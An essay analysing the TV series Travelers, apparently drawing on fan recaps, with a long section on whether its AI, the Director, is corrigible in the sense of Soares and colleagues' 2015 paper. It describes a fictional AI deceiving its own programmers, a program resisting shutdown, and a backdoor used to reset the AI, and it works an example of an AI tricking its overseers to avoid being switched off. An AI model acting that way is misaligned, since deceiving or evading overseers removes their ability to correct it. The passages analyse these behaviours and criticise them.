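Traveler 001 has a separate quarrel with the Director. Donahue complained that season 2 conflates him with the Faction, and asked how he could know about the Faction when he left the future before anyone had changed the past. He could have heard of it from the travelers he tortured, though the series doesn't explain this. He and the Faction are still separate in the season 3 episode "Perrow", in which the Faction tries to capture him, according to the Rotten Tomatoes synopsis. Two episodes later, Metawitches describes him as the Faction's leader.

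Traveler 001's rebellion began on September 11, 2001. The Director had sent him as a test. He was supposed to arrive in the body of a stockbroker in the World Trade Center, send an email confirming that the transfer had worked, and die in the collapse so as not to affect the timeline. The first recap on MetaFilter said that he had been sent to alter the attacks, but commenters corrected this, and Microsoft's synopsis supports the correction.

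According to Metawitches, he instead woke up in the body of Vincent Ingram, a computer technician who had come to fix the stockbroker's frozen machine, so he couldn't send the email. He emptied the stockbroker's safe and told the people in the office to leave with him if they wanted to live, but nobody did. He ran down the stairs from somewhere near the 90th floor and got out.

It is hard to blame Traveler 001 for running. He had been ill for half his life, and according to Metawitches, he volunteered because he was dying. Agreeing to die must have been much easier in that body than in the healthy one he woke up in. Someone who volunteers for a fatal experiment should be allowed to change his mind, and if 001 had stayed, he would have died without sending the message he came to send. But the Director had good reason to worry, because a man who knows the future can do a lot of damage to the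 timeline. 001 went on to make a fortune from what he knew about the future, and he had a son, Taylor.

The Director's response gave 001 good reason to be afraid. His wife, Irene, sent a friend a photograph of him with the baby, and she died when the Director tried to speak through her. Later it used his business partner, Oliver Norton, to tell him that "self-termination" was "required immediately", and Norton died too. 001 tells his therapist all this as proof that he is the victim. He leaves out that he was about to hit Norton over the head with a heavy object when the message came.

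Enrico Colantoni, who plays 001, told the website *TV, eh?* that anybody who knew the future and still feared for his life would be completely paranoid. Fear explains why 001 keeps phones out of his house and runs heavy water through the heating pipes to block transfers, but it doesn't justify what he does to other travelers. In the episode "Jacob", builders find four of them dead in wheelchairs, three months after somebody tortured and shot them. MacLaren tracks down Jacob, the only surviving member of their team (Metawitches, *Travelers Season 2 Episode 3*, 2017). Jacob says that the Director had assigned the team to investigate disappearances like these all over the world. A sniper kills him before he can name the man responsible, but the building belongs to Vincent Ingram.

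Jacob's team was looking for 001 only because he had been abducting people, which Donahue aptly calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. 001 had a right to hide and to defend himself, but most of his victims probably didn't know he existed.

That night 001 sends gunmen to kill MacLaren's team, while the team, without orders, prepares to assassinate him. Messengers stop both attacks, and the one sent to 001 is his own son. A viewer on MetaFilter wondered why the Director did nothing more after finally finding him. The Director was probably offline, and the Faction probably sent both messages. Metawitches thinks the Faction wanted to protect Philip, whom it needed for the plague.

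In the season 2 finale, Simon, the traveler building Vincent's transfer machine, hears Vincent say that people once trusted God with their fate and now obey a machine they built to take God's place just as blindly. The speech makes Vincent sound like a member of the Faction, but it probably comes from Simon's own mind, so it isn't good evidence of Vincent's beliefs. Simon has hallucinations of Vincent, and the MetaFilter recap notes that Simon is alone when Vincent later promises to stay with him.

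001's actions in the same episode are better evidence. He offers MacLaren a truce and promises to face the Director once he has arranged for Taylor's safety. He is having an escape machine built at the time, though one MetaFilter commenter believed he would have kept his word. He then uses the machine to take over his therapist, Dr. Perrow, a healthy woman with a daughter waiting for her at home. He has every right to be angry with the Director for killing Irene, but he inflicts the same kind of loss on Perrow's family.

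### Who kidnapped the team in "Room 101"?

In the fifth episode of season 1, a truck hits the car carrying Carly, Marcy, Philip and Trevor. They wake up in cages, strapped to wheelchairs. A guard wheels them out one at a time to face a screen that displays questions such as "When are you from?" and "What is your mission?" Their captors show Carly a faked video of her baby as a hostage and inject Philip with a drug that makes a historian's memories return too fast. According to Metawitches, Carly bites through the guard's wrist and holds on until he bleeds to death. MacLaren and Boyd, a traveler in the police, rescue the team after three days. By then the team has missed a mission, and nobody knows who kidnapped them.

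Grace says in the season 1 finale that the Faction was responsible for the kidnapping, and that it wanted to test the team's loyalty and stop the mission. She calls the kidnapping her first real proof that the Faction was carrying out its agenda, and says it is why she came to the twenty-first century.

Season 2 contradicts her almost immediately. "Ave Machina" ends with 001 at his computer, watching a battered traveler in a wheelchair and typing "WHEN ARE YOU FROM?" in the same white letters. TV, eh? and MetaFilter both identify 001 as the team's kidnapper. In "Jacob", Philip breaks into 001's files and finds photographs of the travelers he abducted. MacLaren remembers Boyd telling him that teams had been vanishing for a long time, so he reasons that the Faction can't be responsible. Boyd had always assumed the Director was getting rid of them, but she kept working for it.

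Metawitches thinks Grace's mistake makes her motives suspect. She could have invented the story to excuse taking a host without permission and resetting the Director. An honest mistake is more likely, because she doesn't seem to know that 001 is alive. In the hospital she tells Trevor that he has lived longer than any other human in history, and Metawitches points out that 001 must be older.

Grace was right that the Faction had got close to the Director, as the exposure of Traveler 0029 later proved. But the kidnapping that convinced her had nothing to do with the Faction. The Director had known since Irene's photograph that 001 was alive, and it had a team investigating the disappearances, but Grace, its lead programmer, apparently knew about neither.

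## Who can correct the Director or shut it down?

Grace, who helped create the Director, believes she can correct it or shut it down, and she talks about it as a well-made machine. When MacLaren's team learns in the season 1 finale that she has reset it, she compares the reset to pressing Control, Alt and Delete, and can't see why nobody is grateful. Trevor partly shares her attitude. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 7* (2018) attributes this to Grace and Trevor being older than the Director and knowing it as a machine, while the others grew up under its rule. In that episode, MacLaren stares in awe when the Director speaks to him directly, until Grace tells him to stop because she thinks the Director is being an idiot.

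If Grace is right, the travelers don't have to trust the Director blindly, because a person who understands it can find and repair its faults. But the Director might resist, and the wrong people might get hold of the repair tools.

### What makes an AI correctable?

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave AI research the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction from its makers. The paper first appeared in October 2014, two years before *Travelers* premiered (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2014). A corrigible AI tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so it must not build new agents that they can't correct.

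This is hard to achieve because an AI with a goal will usually achieve less of it if somebody turns it off. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't easily solve the problem. In an invented example, an AI scores 100 points if it carries on with its plan, and there is a 50 percent chance that its programmers will press the off button. The AI can lower that chance to 10 percent by tricking them or raise it to 90 percent by provoking them. Either action reduces its score by 5 points if the plan continues. The table gives the AI's average score.

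| Points for shutting down | Leaves the programmers alone | Tricks them into not pressing | Provokes them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

The middle row is the only one where the AI does best by leaving its programmers alone, and there it gains nothing by being on rather than off. Soares and colleagues proved that a reward can be too low or too high in this way, and they knew of no design that met all their requirements. Nayebi (2026) still uses their definition of corrigibility. In the series, the Director later tells Grace that it owes her its life, so it presumably isn't indifferent to being turned off.

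### Grace's reset

Grace had to send a command from our century to the Director's. A transfer could carry it there, and Ellis's backdoor code could get it into the Director.

At Ellis's farm, Grace shows Marcy a screen of code. Marcy can't look away from it, and Grace passes it off as a calibration test. Metawitches recounts that Marcy is back at David's apartment, still deciding whether to let Grace treat her damaged brain, when the transfer starts anyway. In the next episode, Grace explains that a transfer creates a "quantum bridge" between the two times. As the copy of Marcy's mind crossed it, the code she had seen traveled the other way as visual information, reached the Director as a virus and rebooted its operating system.

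Grace reset the Director because she believed the Faction was about to corrupt it, which would have given the Faction control of the past. She expected the Director to come back "more secure than ever". As Metawitches notes, she doesn't seem to have planned how to protect it in the meantime. By her account, the reset took the Director offline only briefly, but the Faction then cut its power, and it stayed off for months.

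This outage is separate from the four hours that come up at Grace's trial, which came before the reset, when Trevor was hiding the school counsellor whose body Grace wanted. According to MetaFilter, a judge tells the court that Grace froze all transfers until she could locate her host. As a result, nobody prevented a train derailment in Germany or a terrorist attack in England. The freeze is good evidence for Grace's view of the Director, because one programmer halted its whole programme without permission, but the two disasters are also a good argument against letting one programmer do that.

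The reset is weaker evidence that the Director accepts correction. The Director thanks Grace afterwards, but she had disguised the command as medical treatment and sent it as a virus, so the Director had no chance to refuse. She may have been hiding the command from the Faction rather than from the Director.

She argues in her defence that the Faction would otherwise have won. Nobody can check this, though the later exposure of a traitor among the senior programmers makes it more believable. At her trial she also takes credit for saving billions of people from the plague. She did help to stop it, but the Faction spread it while the Director was offline.

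Ellis thought the Director had an escape plan. He told Grace and Trevor that if the Faction overran the Director, it could send itself back to the quantum frame in his barn. This would put it out of reach of its attackers, but also of every programmer in the future who might need to turn it off. It would be unfair to hold the plan against the Director, though, because the Faction probably wanted the frame built, and the Director ordered MacLaren to destroy it.

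### Three seconds of power

The Faction proved that people can shut the Director down by cutting off its reactor. In the episode "U235", Grace's team shows how hard it is to keep the Director off.

Grace first plans to use uranium that travelers have been refining to extend the Director's life. The team would take a few kilos to the place where people will one day build the Director and leave the uranium there for several centuries. She says that even a few seconds of power would let the Director take back control. But the Faction steals all 2.4 kilos of the uranium before the team arrives.

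So the team never delivers the uranium. Grace, Philip and Trevor build a device that responds to an emergency signal, which the Director is programmed to broadcast if it loses power. They drive the device across the Canadian border to abandoned mines, the future site of the shelters. While the Faction steals a decoy warhead, Trevor hides the device in another tunnel and switches it on.

Metawitches quotes the explanation from Traveler 4991, who arrives in Forbes's body minutes later. The device's beacon came on almost as soon as the Director lost power, and loyalists eventually dug the device out without the Faction noticing. Its energy source powered the Director for three seconds, long enough for the Director to reroute power to itself, lock the Faction out of the reactor and design a cure for the plague.

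Viewers found this confusing. Metawitches thinks the beacon led the loyalists to the stolen uranium, while two commenters on MetaFilter assumed the device itself supplied the power. One of them objected that nothing of that size could store enough energy. The other asked why the team had lived through months without the Director if the beacon came on at once. The rule about arrivals probably explains the delay, because the Director couldn't send anything to a moment before the Faction's latest message, however soon it recovered in its own time.

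Grace was right that the Director needs people, since it couldn't have restarted without them. But the emergency signal would work the same way if the Director's own programmers had turned it off for a good reason, and anyone loyal enough to answer the signal could undo their decision in three seconds.

### The trial in "Traveler 0027"

Two episodes later, the Director puts Grace on trial. MacLaren's team has captured three Faction members at a lakeside cabin, and newly arrived travelers say the Director wants the prisoners at a secret hearing the next day. A neighbour's daughter, acting as a messenger, gives MacLaren the coordinates of a church, where nobody knows who the defendant is.

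When everyone rises for the judges, three programmers, Travelers 009, 0017 and 0029, overwrite the prisoners. Traveler 009 presides as the Speaker. They charge Grace with conspiracy against the Director and with interrupting the Grand Plan. She asks who is maintaining the Director while they are all in the twenty-first century. They tell her only that they came as instructed, unlike her.

Trevor takes the blame for the four-hour delay because he had hidden the counsellor. According to Metawitches, 0029 then asks Marcy whether she feels restored and suggests that Grace removed her empathy along with her memories. Grace swears that she removed only redundant material, but Marcy has felt numb for months and is inclined to believe 0029.

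Grace tells the judges that they should be thanking her. The next morning they ask who could have corrupted the Director, and she says it must have been a top programmer. When the Speaker asks who the best one is, Grace can't resist saying that she is. She adds that she was the one raising the alarm, but the judges find her guilty.

Guards take Grace to a room with three glass panels. On each panel, a patient in a hospital bed speaks one line for the Director before another patient appears. MetaFilter identifies the lines as dying people's last words. Since speaking through adults usually kills them, the Director has apparently chosen people who were about to die anyway. It tells Grace that she is one of four suspects, that the probability of her guilt is negligible, and that it doesn't yet know which of them is the traitor.

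Outside the church, 0029 apologises to Marcy for what Grace did and offers to recover her lost memories. She gets into his limousine, and he takes her to the quantum frame, where he finds his Faction colleagues dead. She tells him she knows he really wants Ellis's backdoor code, which is still in her brain. In Metawitches' account, she has already overpowered him when MacLaren's team bursts in, while in MetaFilter's account the team holds him at gunpoint. The last shot hints that Traveler 001 killed the Faction members.

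The Director tells Grace that it has found the traitor. She realises that it humiliated her in public as part of a trick, and it replies that it had hoped she would understand. It thanks her for saving its life and says it will miss her. The team then forms a circle around 0029 and holds up phones that give off a high whine, and a new traveler overwrites him.

The episode never shows when the Director told MacLaren about the trick. MacLaren seems to know by the verdict, when he refuses to help Grace but gives Trevor a meaningful nod. The episode also leaves unclear how much of Marcy's bitterness in court was an act.

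The trick worked because a conviction made 0029 feel safe enough to go after the code. But the Director deceived three loyal programmers to catch a disloyal one, and a corrigible AI doesn't deceive its programmers. It has a reasonable excuse for deceiving 009 and 0017, since it couldn't warn them without knowing which judge was the traitor. Its excuse for deceiving Grace is weaker, because it hardly suspected her. It may have thought she would reveal the trick, and she probably would have, since she says whatever comes into her head.

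The definition fits this case poorly because Soares and colleagues describe an AI whose programmers want to correct it, and don't say what it should do when one of them is trying to sabotage it. An AI that obeyed every programmer would have obeyed 0029. By hunting for him, the Director was arguably repairing a broken safety measure, as a corrigible AI should, but it was also deciding for itself who had the right to correct it.

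The series never answers Grace's question about maintenance. By the end of the trial, Ellis and 0029 are dead and the other three senior programmers are living in the twenty-first century. As far as the series shows, the Director sent away the people best able to repair it in order to catch its traitor.

### The program that wanted to continue

In the episode "Naomi", the Director has trouble controlling a program, much as its programmers have trouble controlling the Director. Hackers are about to cause an accident at a nuclear power plant that historically killed 9,000 people at once and ten times as many later. Two travelers disguised as workmen can't get past the plant's security, so the Director turns to Naomi, a schoolgirl whose messenger program can learn. She stops the hackers, but she walks away without pressing the "OK" button on the last screen, and the program stays in her head.

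Grace explains that every messenger program contains a shut-off script that erases the program once the message is complete. She has Naomi stare at a pattern of lights for 20 seconds to deliver the correct script. It seems to work, but that evening Naomi is reciting code again. Her father sends for a priest. Grace returns with a kill switch, which is another pattern of lights, and Naomi fights to get away from it.

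The team takes Naomi to its headquarters, where Marcy injects her with nanites that were meant for a scientist close to a breakthrough in desalination. The program starts taking control of the nanites. Traveler 009 arrives to replace Grace and turns some of the nanites against the others, until Naomi's heart begins to fail. Marcy shocks it back into rhythm. The program appears to be gone, but it has moved into Trevor, whom Naomi bit during the struggle.

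The methods failed because Grace and 009 were trying to turn off a program that had kept learning after the Director released it. Grace's first script was the right one for an ordinary messenger program, but the program was no longer ordinary. Soares and colleagues warn against this approach of building a system that has an incentive to resist its designers and then trying to block each way it might do so.

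The Director succeeds by bargaining. In a conversation transcribed by Metawitches, the program says it wants to continue, and the Director replies that it was never meant to. When the program threatens to find another host, the Director offers it a place inside itself, where it can keep learning for as long as the Director exists. The Director calls this a gift to make up for "my error". The program accepts, and Trevor recovers.

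The Director deserves credit for admitting the mistake and saving Trevor. Still, it had created an agent that neither it nor its programmers could turn off, which a corrigible AI must not do. It then made that agent part of itself without asking any of the programmers. When Grace tries to talk to the Director afterwards, it ignores her.

### Hiding Trevor from the Director

The extraction probably sets off Trevor's brain disorder, temporal aphasia, which makes him freeze for seconds or hours without noticing. The disorder comes from living in too many bodies, and he watched it destroy his wife. The Director spends half of their private conversation apologising. Trevor suggests the Director give his young, healthy body to somebody else, and they agree that a new traveler will overwrite him in 36 hours.

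Grace thinks an implant could bring Trevor out of his episodes, and he reluctantly agrees to try it. She works on the software using Ilsa, the AI through which the Director now speaks. Ilsa projects 70,000 variations, and all of them fail. The Director then interrupts to say that more attempts will fail too, and that the laws of physics rule out a permanent cure. Grace and MacLaren answer that they only want more time, since nobody lives forever.

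Grace then objects that the Director shouldn't even be able to consider a plan that takes a life. This is a strange belief, because the Director had sentenced 0029 to death in front of her friends and had recently ordered Philip to kill a boy. Either she is wrong about her own code or the Director has changed since she wrote it, and both possibilities count against her claim to know its limits exactly.

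The Director replies that the plan was Trevor's idea and that it has to respect his decision. According to Metawitches, the Director adds that Trevor expressed doubts about the implant six minutes earlier. In MetaFilter's account, he confirmed minutes earlier that he was willing to die. In both versions, the Director has been listening to him at the team's headquarters.

Grace already has the data she needs. She goes back and tells the team to turn off the power and take the batteries out of their phones, so that the Director can't get Trevor's position. Trevor is in the middle of an episode, so Marcy can't consult him again before she operates. When he wakes up, he is furious that they broke his agreement. He switches the power back on and waits for the Director to overwrite him, but nothing happens.

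MacLaren thinks they may have changed the Director's mind, while Trevor suggests that the implant has made his body useless as a host. The episode doesn't settle which explanation is right. Metawitches doubts that the Director ever needed this particular body, since more than 150,000 people die every day. In the series finale, Trevor still has the implant and still gets "locked in once in a while". The Director was right that he had no permanent cure, though he did get the extra time his friends thought possible.

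The Director's restraint doesn't show that the team can correct it. The team hid from the Director because they had tried to persuade it and failed, and they wouldn't have needed to hide if they had any control over it. The Director also had a better case than usual, because it was defending Trevor's choice about his own life against friends who had overruled him.

The Director is only partly corrigible. It admits mistakes and usually forgives people who defy it, but it decides which corrections to accept. The only person shown changing how it works does so without telling it first.

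### The code in Marcy's head

The other danger was that the wrong people would get hold of the tools. Ellis came to the twenty-first century to hide his code from the Faction. Grace promised him she would destroy it after using it, but by then Marcy had seen it. The code somehow survived in Marcy's brain through a procedure that erased everything else she had learned in that century.

The code works for anyone who has it, so it is as useful for seizing the Director as for repairing it. As long as only a few people have the code, an enemy knows whom to kidnap. The code puts Marcy in danger even though she doesn't know how to use it.

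Destroying every copy would have protected her, but nobody could then have reset the Director in an emergency. A safer arrangement, which nobody in the series proposes, would be to require several programmers to approve any change. If changes had needed the consent of three of the four surviving senior programmers, 0029 couldn't have corrupted the Director alone, but Grace would also have had to persuade two colleagues before resetting it, without knowing which of the three was the traitor.

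Gizmodo's *Travelers Reminds Us to Never Trust Anybody*, written after the first season, compares the Director to electricity, atomic bombs and smartphones, which were supposed to improve people's lives until human nature turned them into tools of threat and oppression. The comparison fits the fight over the backdoor code very well. It fits the Director less well, especially after season 2, because the Director can put its own designers on trial and threaten people without anybody misusing it.

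The code is still in Marcy's head after the Faction loses interest in it. At the end of season 3, Metawitches recounts, Traveler 001 kidnaps Grace and gives her a truth serum to find out how to extract it.

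## What does the plan do to people who never agreed to it?

Marcy never agreed to carry Ellis's code, but she had at least volunteered for the Director's programme, which the hosts had not. The usual defence of taking their bodies is that they were about to die anyway. *Travelers: Season One Review* (Doux Reviews, 2017) describes the Director's choice as moral because nobody's life ends early and a body merely lasts longer than it would have. But when TV Show Patrol suggested to Brad Wright, the series' creator, that the show was partly about second chances, he replied that this was true "only on the surface", because the people who were supposed to die did die.

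### Were they about to die anyway?

The defence works best for hosts who wanted to die. According to Metawitches, in "Helios 685" travelers take over about 14 elderly cult members who are about to poison themselves, and the engineer Bloom takes over a woman at an assisted suicide clinic. None of them agreed to let a traveler use their body, but they weren't trying to keep the lives they lost.

A television presenter in season 3 is a harder case. His broadcasts against the travelers lead to an attack that kills a politician's wife. In the original history somebody murders him, so he qualifies as a host. A traveler takes over his body before the murder and, as him, publicly apologises for manipulating his followers. The presenter would have died either way, but he might never have taken back what he said.

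The defence fails completely for Grace Day, Trevor's school counsellor. The time of her fatal accident had passed, and she was driving away in good health when the programmer replaced her. Metawitches adds that the programmer had another host available and waited for this one. Trevor didn't ask for her consent when he rescued her either. According to MetaFilter, he was about to inject her with a drug to make her forget when she talked him into letting her walk to the car. She then hit him with a rock and ran. Metawitches objects that he could have lured her away from technology with a convincing story. She would then have had no reason to make the phone call that gave away her position.

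The Director hadn't authorised this overwrite, but its court largely ignores the woman who died, and nobody at the trial accuses the programmer of killing her.

In "Helios 685", the Director itself takes over people who were not dying. Major Gleason's soldiers attack the laboratory where the travelers are preparing to deflect the asteroid. Protocol 3 still forbids the travelers to shoot them, even with a sniper on the roof. The Director then overwrites the soldiers one by one, and Gleason kills each man who changes. He tries to shoot himself to avoid becoming a host, but he is out of bullets. The traveler who replaces him fires the laser, and the laboratory explodes.

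The travelers planned the explosion that was going to kill the soldiers, so it is hard to defend taking them on the grounds that they would have died anyway. Without the explosion, they would have had at least the 18 months until the asteroid struck. If the Director may take anyone its own plan is about to kill, it can take anyone. The truck driver in "17 Minutes" raises a similar problem, because he would have lived if the Director had sent nobody.

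In season 2, the Director overwrites three Faction prisoners, who had themselves stolen their bodies from earlier hosts. It kills them without a trial so that the travelers who replace them can serve as judges at someone else's trial. According to MetaFilter, at the cabin where the team captures the prisoners, Carly shoots a guard who has walked in on two of the transfers, and one of the new arrivals remarks that they needed him for another traveler. The Faction had just tried to kill 2 billion people, so these deaths may be defensible as acts of war, but not as a way of finding a use for people who were already dying.

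Carly's violent ex-boyfriend, Jeff, is a different case because the travelers knew for a long time that he might die. In season 2 he tries to rape Carly, and she nearly beats him to death before Philip stops her. In season 3 he points a gun at her, his countdown begins, and Traveler 5416 replaces him. Traveler 5416 later tells Carly that she forced the Director to act by standing her ground. Metawitches rejects this as blaming the victim of a violent man and argues that the Director had always planned to use Jeff. In its view, he was the sort of man the Faction would recruit, because he had lost his job and his son and was loudly harassing Carly about the travelers, and this made his body perfect for a spy. Traveler 5416 had also trained to impersonate him.

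The training proves little, since the Director learns of a death centuries later and could have prepared a replacement then. The rest of the argument is plausible, but it clears Carly by shifting the blame to the Director. Metawitches suggests that the same plan explains why the Director let Traveler 001 kidnap Jeff and the others close to the team. Jeff made his own choices, and he killed the original Carly in the original history, so it is hard to feel very sorry for him. But if Metawitches is right, the Director let him deteriorate because he would be more useful dead, rather than simply finding him as he was dying.

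### Does a traveler kill the host?

Even in ordinary cases, the Director may be taking over hosts it could have saved. New travelers often survive by doing something that the host could have done. Trevor, for example, gives up a fight he is losing, and Philip drops a syringe. The Director can send text messages, and one sent to each host a minute earlier might have saved them both.

Suppose 5,000 hosts each lose their last five minutes. Compared with the original history, they lose about 17 days of life in total. The loss is 200,000 years if the comparison is instead with a history in which the travelers rescued them and each lived another 40 years.

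The defence relies on the smaller figure, which would be fair if nobody could have saved the hosts. A surgeon who takes a dead man's heart doesn't shorten his life. But if a doctor reached a poisoned patient in time to save him, destroyed his mind, and then gave his body the antidote so that somebody else could live in it, few people would accept the excuse that the patient was dying anyway. A traveler does much the same thing, so the overwrite kills the host. The host may lose only a few minutes of life, but that is only because the travelers weren't going to help, just as the team refused to help the man whose transfer was cancelled in the third episode.

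The Director replaces people instead of saving them mainly because it needs agents. Loyalists can object that every rescued host would change history in ways the Director hasn't calculated, but a traveler living in the host's body changes history too. When a reader of Metawitches raised this point about "Helios 685", Metawitches answered that the travelers alter the timeline constantly and worry about it less than one would expect.

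Some of the host's memories do survive. MacLaren relives memories of his host's marriage, and Marcy eventually recovers some of the original Marcy's memories. But these are more like a record of the host than a surviving part of them, because only someone else can recall them.

### Messengers

Borrowing a child for ten seconds is a much smaller wrong than taking a host, and most people would forgive it if it prevented a disaster. But the Director isn't very considerate about which children it borrows. One is a patient in a hospital corridor, and another is Aleksander, who has to deliver the order to leave him with the couple who are going to kill him. According to MetaFilter's recap, "21C" starts with three girls freezing while out walking with a friend, just before Hall's team drives up to speak to the friend.

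Parents normally decide what strangers may do to their child. When MacLaren wants to take Naomi away for treatment, her father refuses and tries to throw the team out, but his wife sedates him. According to MetaFilter, she is Traveler 5322 and had asked for a programmer's help herself. A stranger in his wife's body has therefore taken the decision from him. The program in Naomi's head would have overwritten her within hours, so treating her was urgent. Risking her in the first place is also defensible, given the accident she prevented.

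When the Director speaks through adults, it often chooses people who are already dying. Irene, the wife of Traveler 001, was not dying, but the Director killed her by speaking through her to reach her husband, who had deserted. It may not have known then that its control could kill a healthy adult, but it must have known by the time it used his business partner, Norton. Traveler 001 was about to attack Norton, so the Director may have counted Norton as already dying.

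### Marcy's reset

Marcy was a volunteer, and the reset saved her life when she was dying, but she hadn't agreed to it. If she had, Grace's treatment of her would be easy to defend. Metawitches reports that Grace refused to consider letting her say no, and Marcy was carrying the reset code before she knew there was a decision to make. The transfer then began while she was waiting to talk to David, ten minutes before her countdown was due to end.

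Metawitches argues that a dying woman is still an adult who can refuse treatment, but also that Marcy overrated the loss of her memories, since anyone who lives can make new ones. The second point would have been a good way to persuade her. Grace was also in a hurry to reset the Director, but Marcy had volunteered to save the future and might well have agreed if Grace had told her the truth.

The restored Marcy doesn't accept Grace's view. She learns that her earlier self hadn't wanted the reset. In MetaFilter's account of "17 Minutes", she tells MacLaren that Grace may have left out some of what made her who she was. In "21C" she tries to recover her lost memories by lying in an ice bath until her heart stops. Metawitches notes that she leaves David a suicide note in case Carly arrives too late to revive her.

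### Kat and David

Kat doesn't know that her husband is dead. She lives with the man in his body, sleeps with him and becomes pregnant by him. Metawitches says that MacLaren "essentially raped" her, and it is hard to disagree, since she had agreed to sleep with her husband, not a stranger. Although MacLaren comes to love her, she still has no choice.

After the flight in "Bishop", Marcy erases Kat's memory of the crash and arranges her home to suggest that she drank too much. At the end of season 2, Kat learns what MacLaren is and slaps him. Metawitches recounts that travelers then drug her again so she forgets rejecting him. She begins to have visions and stops feeling safe with him. When she tries to explain this to their therapist, MacLaren loses his temper and leaves.

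Philip has meanwhile been working on a recording of her voice. In MetaFilter's account of "Naomi", MacLaren shows her the result, a doctored video in which she agrees to take an experimental memory drug. He tells her that she asked for it after a terrorist attack, and that her kidnapper later gave her more. She believes him. MacLaren evidently knows that he should have had her consent, or he wouldn't have needed to forge it. Two episodes earlier he had chosen to forget a day of his own life, and then kept trying to find out what he had forgotten.

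One viewer on MetaFilter accepted that Protocol 5 is important but thought MacLaren should have given up on the marriage and concentrated on the mission. That seems right. Secrecy was a reason to hide the plane crash from Kat, but a divorce wouldn't have exposed anybody. She eventually throws him out because he no longer seems to be the man she first met.

Metawitches complained during the first season that the team drugs, kidnaps or overwrites women who have been its allies, but only lies to Forbes and David. The pattern weakens later, when travelers replace three men, Kyle, Forbes and Jeff.

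David has more choice than Kat. Before he knows what Marcy is, he helps smuggle her out of a hospital by lying in her bed with her sensors attached to him. He stays with her after he learns the truth, but knowing it doesn't keep him safe. Traveler 001's men hold him for 31 hours and, according to Metawitches, beat him worse than the other hostages. He buys a gun and asks Marcy to train him.

Marcy is so worried about David that she injects a communicator under his skin while he is asleep. It later lets her talk to him in an emergency, but she never asked his permission, even though she resents Grace for overriding her own wishes. Metawitches describes the team's disapproval when she has to admit it. By then David has agreed to help a wounded archivist, which leads to David's own death. Unlike Kat, he had some idea of the danger.

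### What can billions of lives justify?

The case for the plan is the number of lives it could save. Helios would drown much of the American east coast and bring shortages and wars from which the world never recovers. The theft of antimatter in the second episode alone saves 11,000 people. If the plan works, even the 200,000 years in the example above are a small loss by comparison, since they equal 40 more years of life for 5,000 people.

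Asking permission would also be difficult. Nobody can explain time travel to a man who is about to inject himself and expect a considered answer, and if he refused, he would still know the secret. Wright told Den of Geek that even the travelers can't know the whole plan, in case somebody compromises them. The danger of exposure is clear in season 3, when the secret gets out and the FBI prepares to attack the teams.

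The objection is that the plan uses people as tools. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, and the Director treats hosts almost exactly that way, because it uses their bodies and identities but erases their minds. Counting the lives saved also sets no limit on what the Director may do. If saving billions of people justifies killing Irene, it also justifies taking healthy hosts whenever that is useful, and the Faction defended its plague with the same kind of reasoning. The rule that hosts must already be about to die did set a limit, but the Director ignores it when it is inconvenient.

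The Director could do most of what the plan requires with less harm to people who never agreed to it. Its easiest practices to defend are taking hosts who have minutes to live and speaking through children for a few seconds. The plan didn't require killing Irene or deceiving Kat with a forged video. It may have required Marcy's reset, but Grace could have asked her first.

### Who is better off in a rewritten history?

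Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a different difficulty for the appeal to billions of lives. Parfit pointed out that each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large changes in history affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population is made up of entirely different people.

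Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for a while and then much worse for centuries. The policy also changes who is born. The people who live in the worse future would never have existed if the community had saved its resources, so if their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. The policy still seems wrong, but it is hard to say why if it harms nobody. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

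The Director's plan poses the same problem in reverse. Deflecting Helios plainly helps people who are alive in 2018 and would otherwise drown. But the people of the shelters are never born, and other people get to live in the world with lakes and birds. The travelers accept this in their vow, and Bloom reminds the team of it before the laser fires. When Dr. Delaney asks afterwards how they will know whether the plan worked, MacLaren says he isn't sure it did, because the travelers are all still there.

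The series doesn't follow Parfit's reasoning consistently. Bloom comes from a future that the travelers have already altered, yet Trevor recognises her as an old friend. By Parfit's reasoning, after centuries of changes in who met whom, someone else should have been born in her place. In the series the same people tend to be born anyway, so some of them, such as the residents of Shelter 41, can gain from a new history.

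If the plan succeeded completely, it would need a different justification. Parfit thought that an outcome could be better without being better for anyone. He argued that if the same number of people will live in either of two outcomes, the one whose people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. This would support the Director's plan if the plan didn't also greatly change how many people live. Parfit looked for a principle that would cover such cases but didn't find one.

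Time travel adds a problem missing from Parfit's example, in which the people who never exist have no lives to lose. The travelers grew up in the shelters and left families there. They can accept the risk that they will never have been born, but they can't consent to it for everyone else.

Parfit's argument also affects how much the Director may do to people like Irene. If the Director does nothing, a person who would have been born centuries later into a green world never exists, and so has no complaint. The Director may still have a good reason to create that future, but it would not be saving that person from harm, and it did harm Irene. What happens to the soldiers in "Helios 685" is easier to justify, because the people whom the asteroid would have drowned were already alive and had as much to lose as Gleason's men.

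## Does the Grand Plan work, and what does the ending show?

The deaths of Gleason's men are easier to defend if deflecting the asteroid, Helios, did some good. MacLaren expected it to. In a line Metawitches quotes, he tells his team, "Prevent Helios, and we prevent the beginning of the fall," and he adds that this calculation started the programme. Netflix calls stopping Helios the team's "primary mission".

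In the original history, astronomers notice Helios 685 sixteen months before it hits the Atlantic, too late to stop it. The travelers act two months before that discovery. They mount an X-ray laser on the roof of Dr. Delaney's laboratory and power it with her antimatter, aiming to push the asteroid off course. Bloom, who has spent her life on the laser, is about to turn the key when the soldiers shoot her, and the traveler in Gleason's body eventually turns it. Metawitches wondered whether he was too late, and complained that the Director could easily have sent the team word of the result. By season 3 the characters speak of Helios as something they stopped, so the laser evidently worked, but the future hardly improved.

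### News from the future

| Who reports | What they say | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler 4024, in "Donner" | The future is little better, or getting worse (accounts differ) | Newly arrived, with no motive to lie |
| Grace, in the season 1 finale | Deflecting Helios had almost no effect | Knows the programme well, but wants to justify her reset |
| Kyle, in "Philip" | The future is not improving, despite the team's fame there | Has secretly joined the Faction |
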